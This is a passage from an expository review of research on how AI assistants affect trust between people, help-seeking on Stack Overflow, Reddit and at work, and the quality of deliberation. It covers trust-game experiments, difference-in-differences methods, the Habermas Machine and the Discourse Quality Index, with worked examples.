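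Glaeser and colleagues had 196 students play a similar game a few weeks after answering a survey. None of ten general questions about trust significantly predicted how much students sent, but answers to the standard questions predicted how much they returned, with a correlation of 0.34. The survey seemed to measure how trustworthy people were rather than how trusting they were. Questions about past behaviour, such as lending money or leaving a door unlocked, better predicted how much people sent, though the correlation was only 0.22.

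Studies of German and Dutch households later found the opposite pattern. Sapienza, Toldra-Simats and Zingales (2013) offered an explanation in *Understanding Trust*, based on 502 business students who played both roles with $50. They argued that the amount people send depends on their generosity and willingness to take risks as well as their beliefs about others. A student who sends $12.50 and expects nothing back may simply want to be fair, since both players would then have $37.50.

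Sapienza and colleagues also asked students how much they expected to get back. Students who gave the trusting answer in the survey expected higher returns on large transfers. Students also tended to assume that others would behave as they did, which could explain why trustworthy students at Harvard gave trusting answers. If people send less money after an AI assistant is introduced, researchers therefore need to ask those people what they expect from others before concluding that trust has fallen.

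### When ChatGPT plays for someone else

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, used five two-player games to study how people treat someone whose decisions ChatGPT makes. Of the 3,552 participants, 2,905 played for real money and 647 tried to tell human decisions from ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT decided for a player, that player still received the winnings.

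The games were as follows:

- **Trust game:** Both players start with 5 units. The sender can send 2 units or nothing, and the receiver gets triple the amount and can return any of it.
- **Prisoner's dilemma:** Players get 5 units each if both cooperate and 3 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 1 and the other gets 8.
- **Stag hunt:** Players get 8 units each if both cooperate and 4 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5.
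- **Coordination game:** Players each pick one of five planets and earn more if they pick the same one.
- **Ultimatum game:** One player offers the other a share of 10 units. If the other rejects the offer, both get nothing.

In each pair, one player had ChatGPT's support. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three arrangements. In the first, there was a 50% chance that ChatGPT would decide in place of the supported player. In the second, the supported player chose whether to delegate the decision to ChatGPT. In both, the partner made one decision for the case where the person was deciding and another for the case where ChatGPT was. In the third, the supported player could delegate secretly, so the partner made a single decision without knowing whether the person or ChatGPT was deciding.

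| Partner's behaviour | A person decides | ChatGPT decides | Partner doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent money in the trust game | 74% | 62% | 72% |
| Units returned in the trust game, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 | 2.50 |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% | 57% |
| Cooperated in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% | 75% |
| Picked the most popular planet | 69% | 60% | 70% |
| Units offered in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 | 4.69 |

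The last column comes from the preprint, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024). The preprint's figures for the other two columns are within one percentage point of the published ones.

People were less trusting, trustworthy, cooperative and generous when they knew ChatGPT was making the decisions. The declines ranged from about 0.14 to 0.26 standard deviations, and trust fell the most. Nearly half the participants had used ChatGPT before, but this experience did not significantly reduce the effect.

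The fall in trustworthiness tells us the most about relations between people. Players returned 0.2 units less on average when ChatGPT had sent them money on someone's behalf than when that person had sent it themselves. They were no more generous when ChatGPT had taken over by chance than when the other player had chosen to delegate, so they don't seem to have been punishing the choice. In a questionnaire, they reported caring less about equality when the AI decided, even though a person still received the money they returned.

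The design may have exaggerated the difference, because asking someone to make one decision for a human and another for ChatGPT, side by side, encourages them to treat the two differently. Someone who receives a single message from a colleague's assistant isn't presented with both choices at once.

### Was the distrust a mistake?

In the trust game, people had good reason to be wary. ChatGPT often sent money but returned little when it was the receiver.

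In the stag hunt, they were wrong. Let *p* be the chance that the other side cooperates. Cooperating is the better choice on average if

8*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > 5*p* + 4(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be above one half. ChatGPT cooperated every time. The 30% of people who refused to cooperate with it therefore earned 5 units instead of 8, and the person it was playing for got 1 instead of 8.

The preprint estimated that reactions to AI reduced payoffs by 6%, but it did so by matching people's decisions with those of other people. For the published article, Dvorak and colleagues also simulated games using ChatGPT's actual decisions. ChatGPT's involvement raised average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and ultimatum game, because it cooperated and made generous offers. It lowered payoffs in the coordination game, because it rarely picked the most popular planet. People can therefore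 trust each other less and still end up with more money, at least in games like these.

### The benefit of the doubt

When people didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved much as they did towards a person, even though they correctly expected others to delegate to ChatGPT. Participants delegated 38% of their decisions when their partner would know and 41% when it was secret. They delegated more than half of their decisions about whether to send money in the trust game.

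Suppose people had guessed that there was a 41% chance of facing ChatGPT and adjusted their trust accordingly. The share sending money would have been about

0.59 × 74% + 0.41 × 62% = 69%.

The actual share was 72%. That gap could be due to chance, but cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was also higher than this calculation predicts, at 57% instead of 53%. But offers in the ultimatum game were almost exactly as predicted, so people may not have given strangers the benefit of the doubt in every game.

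Some participants may have delegated only to save effort, because delegating meant they didn't have to write a short justification for their decision. Their partners would have had little chance of noticing. The 647 judges generally couldn't identify ChatGPT's decisions from the decisions alone, though they usually did better than chance when they also saw its more technical justifications.

These results create a problem for rules that require people to disclose their use of AI. People cooperated less when AI use was disclosed, and secrecy avoided this by withholding information they might want. Dvorak and colleagues recommend combining disclosure with measures that give people reasons for trust, such as independent testing.

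### Promises written by AI

An assistant can also write what people say to each other and leave the decisions to them. Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues tested this in *Trust in times of AI* (2023) with 541 pairs of people in Britain. The first player could stay out, which gave both players £1.25, or go in and depend on the second player. The second player could then keep £3.50 and leave the first with nothing, or take £2.50 and roll a die that gave the first player a five-in-six chance of £3.

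Some pairs couldn't communicate. In a second group, the second player could write a message before the first player decided. In a third group, the second player could either write a message or send one of five promises that ChatGPT had written, and both players knew these promises were available.

| | No messages | Own messages | Own or AI-written messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second players who promised to roll | – | 56% | 82% |
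| First players who went in | 42% | 56% | 51% |
| First players who went in after a promise | – | 62% | 57% |
| Second players who rolled | 46% | 66% | 76% |
| Second players who kept their promise | – | 79% | 78% |

With AI available, promises became more common and people kept them just as often, but first players seemed to believe them less. The evidence for lower belief is weak because a gap between 62% and 57% could easily be due to chance with about 100 promises in one group and 150 in the other. First players also expected fewer people to keep their promises when AI was available (57% compared with 63%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

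First players may have become more suspicious of silence when AI-written promises were available, as only 9 of the 32 who received no message went in. Bogliacino and colleagues suggest that people read more into silence when a promise takes only a click. The same might happen with thank-you notes or condolences if everyone knows an assistant can write them in seconds.

Useful warnings also nearly disappeared. When second players had to write their own messages, 15% of the messages advised the first player to stay out, and only 37% of the people who sent this advice went on to roll. When AI-written promises were available, only one person sent a warning. The study's design may have caused much of this change, because all five ready-made messages were promises to roll, whereas a real assistant would write a warning if asked.

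### When the partner is the AI itself

In both experiments, the money at stake belonged to people. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) instead had 2,400 people in six countries play a trust game with an AI as the receiver. Participants first chatted with one of four versions of GPT-4o, which differed in how humanlike they were. Each then had 100 points and could send any number to the AI, which received triple the amount and decided how many to return.

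People saw the most humanlike version as more human than the least humanlike one and sent it more messages, but they entrusted it with almost exactly the same number of points. The trial was large enough to rule out a difference of 0.20 SD or more across the six countries combined, though not within each country.

This game measures trust in an AI, which isn't a relational outcome. Participants knew that the AI's goal was to maximize its own points, so someone who sent it very little might still trust a neighbour with their house keys. A developer could increase users' trust in an assistant by making it more reliable, without changing how much the users trust one another.

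The two kinds of trust could also rise and fall together. *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?* (2026) surveyed people in China and the United States and found that those who trusted AI more also tended to trust other people more, both close and distant. This doesn't suggest that trust in AI replaces trust in people, but the correlation may exist because some people are more trusting in general.

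### Trust that people haven't earned

More trust is an improvement only if the people who receive it are trustworthy. In the game with promises, a first player who goes in with someone who rolls the die gets £3 × 5/6 = £2.50 on average. Staying out pays £1.25, so going in pays better on average only if more than half of second players roll. Without messages, 46% rolled, and going in was worth about £1.14. With AI-written messages available, 76% rolled and going in was worth about £1.89, yet almost half of first players stayed out. Persuading more first players to go in would have lost them money on average without messages, but earned them money when AI-written messages were available.

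Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches how trustworthy others are. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) found that AI can disturb this match even when it behaves well. In two experiments with 675 people, participants repeatedly chose which of two candidates, if either, to trust with 10 points, which the experimenters tripled. In some groups, a third of the players were bots running on GPT-4o. The bots returned about 19 points on average, compared with 11 for the human candidates in the same groups.

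In the first experiment, nobody told participants about the bots. Participants judged the human candidates fairly accurately at first, but by the last round they expected people to return 13.7 points, when people actually returned 9.7, less than the 10 points handed over. Jiang and colleagues conclude that participants had credited humans with the bots' generosity. A survey of these participants might have found a welcome increase in trust between people, even though people had become no more trustworthy.

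Labels helped in the second experiment, but only after a while. Participants who invested chose humans 59% of the time in the first two rounds but 42% in the last five, having learned that bots returned more. They also lost less through poor choices than participants who saw no labels. The reluctance that Dvorak and colleagues found in single encounters may therefore fade with experience, at least where the AI treats people well. But labels did not significantly reduce how much participants overestimated other humans.

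The same caution applies to trust in institutions, since people may be right to distrust a public system that has failed them.

### From single games to neighbours and colleagues

In one-shot games, players can't build a reputation, retaliate or ask each other questions, so the games are a reasonable model of a single online sale between strangers but a poor model of an office. If a payroll clerk lets an assistant answer a colleague's request for help, the colleague can ask the clerk about it later and will remember whether the answer was good. Harvard students who had known each other longer or had more friends in common generally trusted each other more and returned more money in a trust game.

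Repeated contact could make the effects of AI smaller or larger. Colleagues may learn that someone who uses an assistant is as dependable as before. They may also feel slighted each time a personal question gets an automated reply, and gradually stop asking. Dvorak and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to repeated interactions. Their experiment used a version of ChatGPT from early 2023, and people have had much more contact with AI since then.

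There is very little evidence from outside the laboratory. Researchers do not seem to have tested whether using AI assistants changes how people answer the survey question of whether most people can be trusted. In *Observer Perceptions of GenAI Use and Interpersonal Trust* (2026), 406 people recalled others' use of generative AI. Participants who reported more AI use by others trusted those people less, partly because they saw them as less warm and less competent. The link was weaker when participants thought the others knew how to use AI well. People may also be quicker to notice or suspect AI use by someone they already distrust.

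In a US poll reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), 69% of adults said that AI will weaken bonds between people, including 33% who expected it to weaken them a lot. The poll measured what people expect, so it doesn't show that trust has fallen.

Adding the standard trust question to a trial like Zhao and colleagues' two-week break from AI would be easy, but the trial would have to be much larger. Reliably detecting an increase from 40% to 45% in the share who say that most people can be trusted would take about 1,530 people in each group, roughly five times as many as Zhao and colleagues had. Two weeks may also be too short to change a belief about people in general.

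For a neighbourhood or workplace, answers to a more specific question about trust would be easier to check. Sapienza and colleagues asked their students how likely a stranger would be to return a lost wallet containing $1,000, and the average answer was 35%. Evaluators could ask residents a similar question about a smaller sum before and after an assistant comes into use, and leave some addressed wallets in the street each time. They could then see whether trust had changed, and whether it matched the share of wallets returned.

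## Help-seeking on Stack Overflow, on Reddit and among colleagues

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Someone with a puzzling error message can often find an answer that a stranger posted years ago to the same problem. A programmer who asks an AI assistant instead may get a faster answer, but the exchange leaves nothing on the site for the next person with that problem. To detect this loss, researchers have to measure the whole community, for instance by counting the questions and answers its members post.

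### Fewer than 1,000 questions a month

People posted about 207,000 questions on Stack Overflow in March 2014, its busiest month, and about 109,000 in November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of November 2022. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports 969 questions for September 2026. These counts leave out deleted questions. As PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) explains, moderators and users have had longer to delete old questions than new ones, so the real fall is probably steeper.

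The decline began years before ChatGPT. Between 2020 and 2022, the number of new questions fell by about 15% a year. At that rate, people would still have posted about 58,000 questions in September 2026, sixty times the actual number. The earlier trend can't explain a gap that large, but ChatGPT may not account for all of it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* notes that from about 2020 developers were joining programming groups on Discord and Telegram, where asking a question was more relaxed. Members also have less reason to stay on a shrinking site, so a small loss of members can lead to a larger one.

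### Difference-in-differences, step by step

The payroll firm could compare its northern and southern offices by difference-in-differences, and researchers can compare websites in the same way. The following weekly question counts are invented:

| Questions per week | Early 2021 | Early 2022 | Early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming site | 1,250 | 1,000 | 700 |
| Mathematics site | 500 | 500 | 450 |

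Assume that ChatGPT was good at programming in early 2023 but too poor at mathematics to draw people away from the mathematics site. The calculation for 2022 to 2023 then has three steps:

1. The mathematics site fell from 500 questions to 450, or by 10%. This is the estimate of what would have happened without ChatGPT.
2. A 10% fall would have left the programming site with 1,000 × 0.9 = 900 questions. This is its counterfactual.
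3. It actually had 700, and 700 / 900 = 0.78, so the estimated effect of ChatGPT is a fall of 22%.

The calculation uses percentages because the sites differ in size. Subtracting the raw losses assumes that the larger site would otherwise have lost 50 questions, the same number as a site half its size.

The method depends on the parallel trends assumption, which is that both sites would have changed by the same percentage without ChatGPT. Researchers can't check this directly, but they can run a placebo test, which applies the same calculation to an earlier period. In this example, the mathematics site held steady between 2021 and 2022 while the programming site shrank by 20%, so the test gives an "effect" of −20% for a year in which ChatGPT didn't exist. Most of the 22% may therefore be a decline that was already under way.

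### What the 2024 studies compared

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two were for mathematics, which ChatGPT did badly at the time. The others were Stack Overflow's Russian version and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, because OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The model was, in simplified form,

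log(weekly posts) = site + week + β × (Stack Overflow after the release).

The site term accounts for lasting differences in size, and the week term accounts for anything that affected all five sites at once, such as a holiday. After these adjustments, β was −0.163, which means Stack Overflow had about 15% fewer posts than expected over the six months after the release (e^−0.163 ≈ 0.85). The gap widened to about 25% by the end of April 2023. The researchers call 25% a lower bound because some people on the comparison sites were probably using ChatGPT too.

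Those figures combine questions and answers. Questions alone fell by an estimated 10%, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level. This suggests that people cut back on answering more than on asking.

The five sites had followed similar trends before ChatGPT's release, and the result held when the researchers allowed each site its own trend. But the estimated effect of ChatGPT also includes anything else that affected only Stack Overflow in those months, such as the site's ban on AI-written posts, which began within a week of the release. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) cites earlier research in which both questions and answers declined after such bans.

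The comparison was also no longer valid by 2024, because language models had become much better at mathematics and people in Russia and China had capable models of their own. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues therefore didn't extend their estimate, and it doesn't show how much of the later collapse AI caused.

In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) compared the change in questions on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release with the change over the same weeks a year earlier, for each of the 50 most popular topics. A steady decline cancels out because it appears in both years, but a decline that was speeding up would look like an effect of ChatGPT. They found a marked drop in questions, mostly in topics with plenty of public code for a model to learn from, and estimated that the site lost about 12% of its daily visits.

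The two studies differ on who left. Burtch and colleagues found that the average age of questioners' accounts rose, which suggests that newcomers were leaving. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that first-time posters cut back by only about 8%, compared with 22% for people with one to 100 previous posts. The findings may conflict partly because the first study measured account age and the second counted posts, so someone who opened an account five years ago and has posted twice would be an old user in one and an inexperienced user in the other. More recently, The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) described a University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors in which the most highly rated users withdrew at an accelerating pace.

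### Did social ties protect Reddit?

Burtch and colleagues ran the same analysis on Reddit communities devoted to the same programming topics and found no sign of a decline. They attribute the difference between Reddit and Stack Overflow to social ties. Earlier research had described Reddit's developer communities as more sociable, and an AI assistant can explain an error message but is a poor substitute for company. The researchers advise people who run online communities to encourage socializing as protection against AI.

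This explanation is plausible, but they didn't measure anyone's social ties, and the two sites differ in other ways. An industry commentator quoted by Techzine suggests that engineers go to Reddit to discuss subjects they care about, and to Stack Overflow for technical answers. If so, Reddit may have held up because ChatGPT couldn't replace those discussions, even if the members were strangers to each other. Stack Overflow was also known for its harsh moderation. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, ignored or voted down without explanation. People who already disliked the site would have been quick to leave once they had an alternative.

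In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) studied 26 Reddit communities where a good reply is a fact, a procedure or a diagnosis, such as those for legal advice, personal finance and technical support. They compared these with 90 hobby communities, such as knitting and houseplants, where people mostly share projects and photos. If social ties kept people on Reddit, the factual communities should have been the most likely to lose activity to ChatGPT.

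Posts in the factual communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities from December 2021–May 2022 to the same months a year later. That rise could be due to chance, but the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. Factual help-seeking on Reddit therefore held up too, which weakens the case that strong ties were the reason. Strong ties could still be the reason, because even a legal advice forum may be friendlier than Stack Overflow. The comparison also covers only the first six months after ChatGPT's release, when many people had not yet tried it.

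Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated their calculation at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT couldn't have had any effect. The numbers of posts in different kinds of community had been diverging all along, at rates as large as the effects that other researchers had attributed to ChatGPT. In communities for idle curiosity, such as one where people ask for simple explanations, posts fell by 18.3% after the release (p = 0.002). This isn't clear evidence of an effect of AI, because those communities had already been shrinking by about 18% a year compared with the hobby groups.

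Some researchers expect people to take their most personal problems to an AI first because it won't judge them. Testing this rival to the social-fabric explanation requires comparing personal with factual communities. Drift also prevents a clean test here, because the two groups were already diverging before ChatGPT.

The number of posts could also have held steady while people wrote fewer of them, if AI-written posts made up the difference. Ibrahim and Zaki ran detection software on 274,411 posts and estimated that the AI-written share had risen by 2 to 3 percentage points more in factual communities than in hobby ones. This was too small to hide even the smallest decline that others had reported for Reddit, which would have required 5.1 points. Such software often misjudges individual posts, but comparing changes between groups cancels out errors that stay constant over time.

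### Asking a colleague after asking an assistant

Nobody keeps a public count of the questions colleagues ask each other. Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, instead asked 248 American knowledge workers to imagine working on a presentation due that day. Each read about ten short invented scenarios. In most of them, the participant had already used an AI tool for the task. For each scenario, participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would value, seek and use a named colleague's feedback. The analysis covered 2,444 responses.

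| Task | Change in willingness to seek help when AI had been used, in points |
|---|---|
| Brainstorming | −0.41 |
| Checking a piece of work | −0.26 |
| Getting reassurance about one's own view | −0.17 (not significant) |
| Looking up information | −0.12 (not significant) |
| All tasks | −0.24 |

People's willingness to ask colleagues changed least for looking up information, such as a payroll clerk's question about back pay. They were probably already reluctant to bother a colleague with such questions. The larger drop for brainstorming is more worrying, since colleagues can suggest ideas the asker would not have thought of. One participant expected better ideas from the AI than from coworkers. Even so, average willingness to ask colleagues stayed above the midpoint of the scale for every task.

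The tool was private in half of the AI scenarios, and in the other half colleagues could see the conversation in a shared workspace. Participants were 0.31 points more willing to seek help with the shared version. Given the average drop of 0.24 points, this implies drops of roughly 0.39 points for private use and 0.09 for shared use. Participants explained that a colleague would already know the background and could see that they had tried to solve the problem themselves.

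This is encouraging, but none of the scenarios without AI included a shared workspace. Colleagues who can see a draft in an ordinary shared document might be just as easy to approach. If so, the benefit comes from working in the open and has little to do with AI. Chow and colleagues also warn that a shared workspace could shift effort onto the helper, who has to read a long exchange with a chatbot before helping.

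Vignettes let researchers change one detail at a time and assign the versions at random. But they record what people think they would do. In practice, a colleague may be in a meeting when someone plans to ask her, or the question may come up unplanned over lunch. The typical participant spent 37 seconds on each scenario. Participants saw scenarios both with and without AI, so they could have guessed the purpose of the study. All of them used AI at work at least a few times a week and none distrusted it, so the results may not apply to more reluctant users. The word "erosion" in the title goes beyond the data, because a relationship erodes over months and each scenario describes a single afternoon.

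Some evidence comes from real workplaces and classrooms, but it is mixed. Chow and colleagues describe a survey of service employees in China in which those who worked more with AI sought less help, apparently because they felt more able to cope alone. Unlike the vignettes, the survey was about the employees' real jobs, but it can't rule out that self-reliant people use AI more. Chow and colleagues also cite early evidence that students with access to generative AI ask classmates and instructors for help less often. In other research they cite, frequent users of AI at work were lonelier, but they also felt a greater need for company and gave their colleagues more help.

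### What a trial of individuals leaves out

An ordinary randomized trial can completely miss the loss of shared knowledge. In an invented example, 100 programmers at a firm each post two questions a month on an internal forum, and each answer saves later readers a total of five hours, spread evenly across the staff. The firm gives an AI assistant to 50 of the programmers, chosen by lottery. The assistant saves each of them eight hours a month, and they stop posting on the forum.

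The forum now gets 100 fewer questions a month, which costs later readers 500 hours, or five hours for each of the 100 programmers.

| Hours per person per month | With the assistant | Without the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by the assistant | +8 | 0 |
| Lost because the forum has fewer answers | −5 | −5 |
| Change since before the trial | +3 | −5 |

The evaluators compare the two groups and find that the assistant saves 3 − (−5) = 8 hours a month. But the average programmer has lost an hour. If the firm then gives everyone the assistant, the forum loses all its questions and each person ends up two hours worse off than at the start (8 − 10 = −2). The evaluators missed this because the forum's decline hurt both groups equally, so subtracting one group's result from the other's cancelled it out.

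The example assumes that the assistant can't supply the missing answers itself, and the loss is smaller if it can. For well-known problems it usually can, partly because developers trained models on answers from sites like Stack Overflow. The risk is greater for new software and for facts that only the firm's own staff know. Cornelißen describes teams in which five people now ask their own AI tools the same question and get five slightly different answers, none of which reaches the team's shared notes. *Beyond Code* (2025) makes a similar point about free software projects, which depend on programmers passing knowledge to one another.

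People who never use AI can still lose contacts and sources of answers when others use it. A programmer who avoids assistants and posts on Stack Overflow today can hear from far fewer people than in 2022. In an office, an experienced clerk who used to get questions from every newcomer may no longer know who the newcomers are. Researchers could detect these effects with a lottery among whole communities, like the one in Sierra Leone, but not with the two-week break from AI assistants. There is only one Stack Overflow, so researchers can't randomize it and have to rely on methods such as difference-in-differences.

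### When fewer questions are an improvement

A community loses nothing when some questions go to an AI assistant instead. Experienced users tire of answering the same question repeatedly, and beginners can ask a machine without the embarrassment of having strangers downvote their question. Stack Overflow's head of community, in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), says that 64% of respondents to the company's latest developer survey visit the site less often for simple questions, while developers also report asking more advanced ones. The survey by Stack Overflow (2026) had 30,903 responses, but programmers who had stopped visiting the site altogether were probably less likely to answer it.

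Two studies support the idea that easy questions disappeared first. Burtch and colleagues found that questions on Stack Overflow became more complex after ChatGPT's release, though they measured complexity only by how many long words a question contained. *Engagement or Entanglement* reports fewer posts but better and more complex questions on a leading question-and-answer site. But the loss of duplicate questions can't explain much of the fall in posts, since del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite an estimate that duplicates made up only about 3% of posts. The same study found no significant change in the votes that posts received, which suggests that good posts disappeared along with bad ones.

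A rise in average difficulty can also be misleading, because the average goes up if easy questions disappear faster than hard ones. By September 2026, the monthly total was 0.9% of the November 2022 figure. Even if every remaining question were hard, people would be asking fewer hard questions than before, unless hard ones had made up less than 0.9% of the total in 2022. Some hard questions may have moved to other forums, or assistants may now answer them well. To find out, researchers could count how many hard questions people ask and get answered each month across several sites, and follow a sample of former members to see where they now take their problems.

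Effects on help-seeking are easier to judge in a workplace, where evaluators can ask everyone involved. At the payroll firm, they could record who asks whom for help, and on what, for several months before and after the assistant arrives. If routine questions fall but newcomers still consult as many different colleagues about difficult cases, the firm has probably lost little, and its senior staff are interrupted less. If newcomers can name fewer people they would feel comfortable asking, the firm has lost something even if payroll closes a day sooner. The evaluators should also ask senior staff whether they miss the questions. The firm could introduce the assistant in one office at a time and use the remaining offices as the comparison. Records from the earlier months would show whether help-seeking in the offices was already diverging.

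## The Habermas Machine and the quality of discussion

Deliberation is discussion in which people give each other reasons before they decide something together. Counting how often people turn to one another doesn't measure how well they deliberate, because neighbours can meet every week without giving each other reasons. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could help small groups in the United Kingdom agree on political questions. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind. They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

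### From five opinions to one statement

The Machine works like a mediator who visits the parties to a dispute in separate rooms. Group members never talk to each other. A typical group of five spends about 15 minutes on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each member has five minutes to write an opinion in private. The average opinion is 65 words long.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate statements of the group's common ground.
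3. A smaller model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, based on that member's opinion.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to produce several statements.
5. Members rank these statements themselves, and each writes a private critique of the winner.
6. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements. Members rank those too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

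The simulated election uses the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time. Suppose five residents are discussing whether to close their High Street to cars, and the model predicts these rankings:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Close it every day | Close it on Saturdays | Leave it open |
| Two | Leave it open | Close it on Saturdays | Close it every day |
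| One | Close it on Saturdays | Leave it open | Close it every day |

The Saturday closure wins because three of the five members prefer it to closing the street every day, and three prefer it to leaving the street open. If only first choices counted, it would come last with one vote. The method also prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote, which is useful when one model has drafted them all.

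### Preferred statements and narrower divisions

The experiments had 5,734 participants. In one, 75 groups each had a randomly chosen sixth member who acted as a human mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay for writing statements the group preferred. Members saw one statement from the Machine and one from the mediator, and preferred the Machine's 56% of the time. The Machine's statements were longer, at 126 words compared with 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after adjustment for length. The mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show that the Machine would beat a professional.

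Members also preferred the revised statements to the original ones 64% to 68% of the time. To check whether members favoured the revised statements because they had worked on them for longer, Tessler and colleagues had another 50 groups write critiques and then rank statements that either used or ignored them. The statements that used the critiques ranked higher.

The researchers measured division by the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of an issue, so a higher score means less division. A group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. After using the Machine, groups scored about 8 points higher on average. In a group of five with nobody neutral, one person joining the majority adds 40 points, so the average gain is equivalent to one person changing sides in every five discussions.

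In 75 comparison groups, members read and rated each other's opinions but saw no group statements. Their agreement did not change, so reading other people's views was not enough to bring them together. But members couldn't ask each other questions or reply, so the experiment doesn't show whether the Machine works better than an ordinary conversation. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly when the human mediator's statement had won, so any good statement from a mediator may have the same effect, whether or not AI wrote it.

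In groups that disagreed at the start, opinions drifted towards the majority overall, but the critiques gave minorities extra influence over the wording of the statements. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. To measure influence over the wording, the researchers used software to place each opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". Minorities made up 29% of these groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. This measure is rough, because an opinion's position on the line explained only 41% of the variation in how people rated their own stance.

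The researchers then repeated the procedure with a sample of 200 people that matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. Participants discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions in spring 2023, and their groups again became less divided. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier asylum rules rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements had caused the shifts. Unlike a full citizens' assembly, the sessions included no expert testimony.

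### Scoring what people say to each other

All these results concern a text or people's opinions. Researchers can judge a discussion itself by scoring what the participants say. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) introduced the Discourse Quality Index (DQI) for this, which is also based on Habermas's ideas. Coders divide a debate into speeches and score every speech that contains a demand, which is a proposal about what should or should not be done.

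In an invented example, parents who run a reading club at the library ask the council to close the High Street on Saturdays because the traffic is dangerous. Shopkeepers warn that they would lose customers. At a public meeting, Asha says, "Close the street on Saturdays, for the families who use the library. The shopkeepers are only objecting because they're greedy."

Dan, who owns a shop, answers, "The parents who run the club do wonderful work, and they've made a fair request and a good point about the traffic. But some of my customers can't walk far, so they couldn't reach me if nobody could drive in. Could we close it only until noon?"

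| Category | Scale | Asha | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0 (interrupted) to 1 (speaks freely) | 1 | 1 |
| Level of justification | 0 (no reason) to 3 (two or more complete reasons) | 1 | 2 |
| Content of justification | 0 (group interests), 1 (neutral), 2 (common good) | 0 | 0 and 2 |
| Respect for the groups a policy would help | 0 (only negative) to 2 (openly positive) | 1 | 2 |
| Respect for other people's demands | 0 (only negative) to 2 (openly positive) | 0 | 2 |
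| Respect for counterarguments | 0 (ignored) to 3 (valued) | 1 | 3 |
| Constructive politics | 0 (holds a fixed position) to 2 (offers a relevant compromise) | 0 | 2 |

Asha gets 1 for justification because she gives a reason but doesn't explain how the closure would help families. Dan gets 2 because he explains why his customers couldn't reach the shop. He also gets two codes for content, one for speaking for a particular group and one for the common good. The index counts helping the least advantaged as a form of the common good, and people who can't walk far might qualify. Another coder could reasonably disagree.

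Steenbergen and colleagues tried the index on a 1998 House of Commons debate about women's issues. One version of their total adds the scores for level of justification, respect for groups and respect for counterarguments, plus one point for any appeal to the common good. By this measure, Asha scores 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3 out of 9, and Dan scores 2 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 8. The ten Commons speeches they could score this way averaged 6.6. The totals are useful for comparing discussions, but Bächtiger and Lindell point out that researchers have not established what score counts as high or low quality.

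The index leaves out sincerity, because coders can't observe it. Dan may have praised the parents only to sound reasonable. It also excludes humour and tone of voice, and it can't show whether Asha listened to his answer.

### Agreement without good discussion

A group can reach agreement through a bad discussion. If Asha offends the shopkeepers so much that they stop coming to meetings, the people who remain may agree unanimously to close the street. Or everyone might endorse a statement that the High Street should be "safe and welcoming", which doesn't settle whether to close it. A group can also discuss an issue well without agreeing. Asha might answer Dan as thoughtfully as he answered her, and both might keep their original opinions.

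A third kind of measure is change of opinion. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes deliberative polls, in which organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. The change in their answers measures the combined effect of reading, listening to experts and talking, but not the quality of the discussion.

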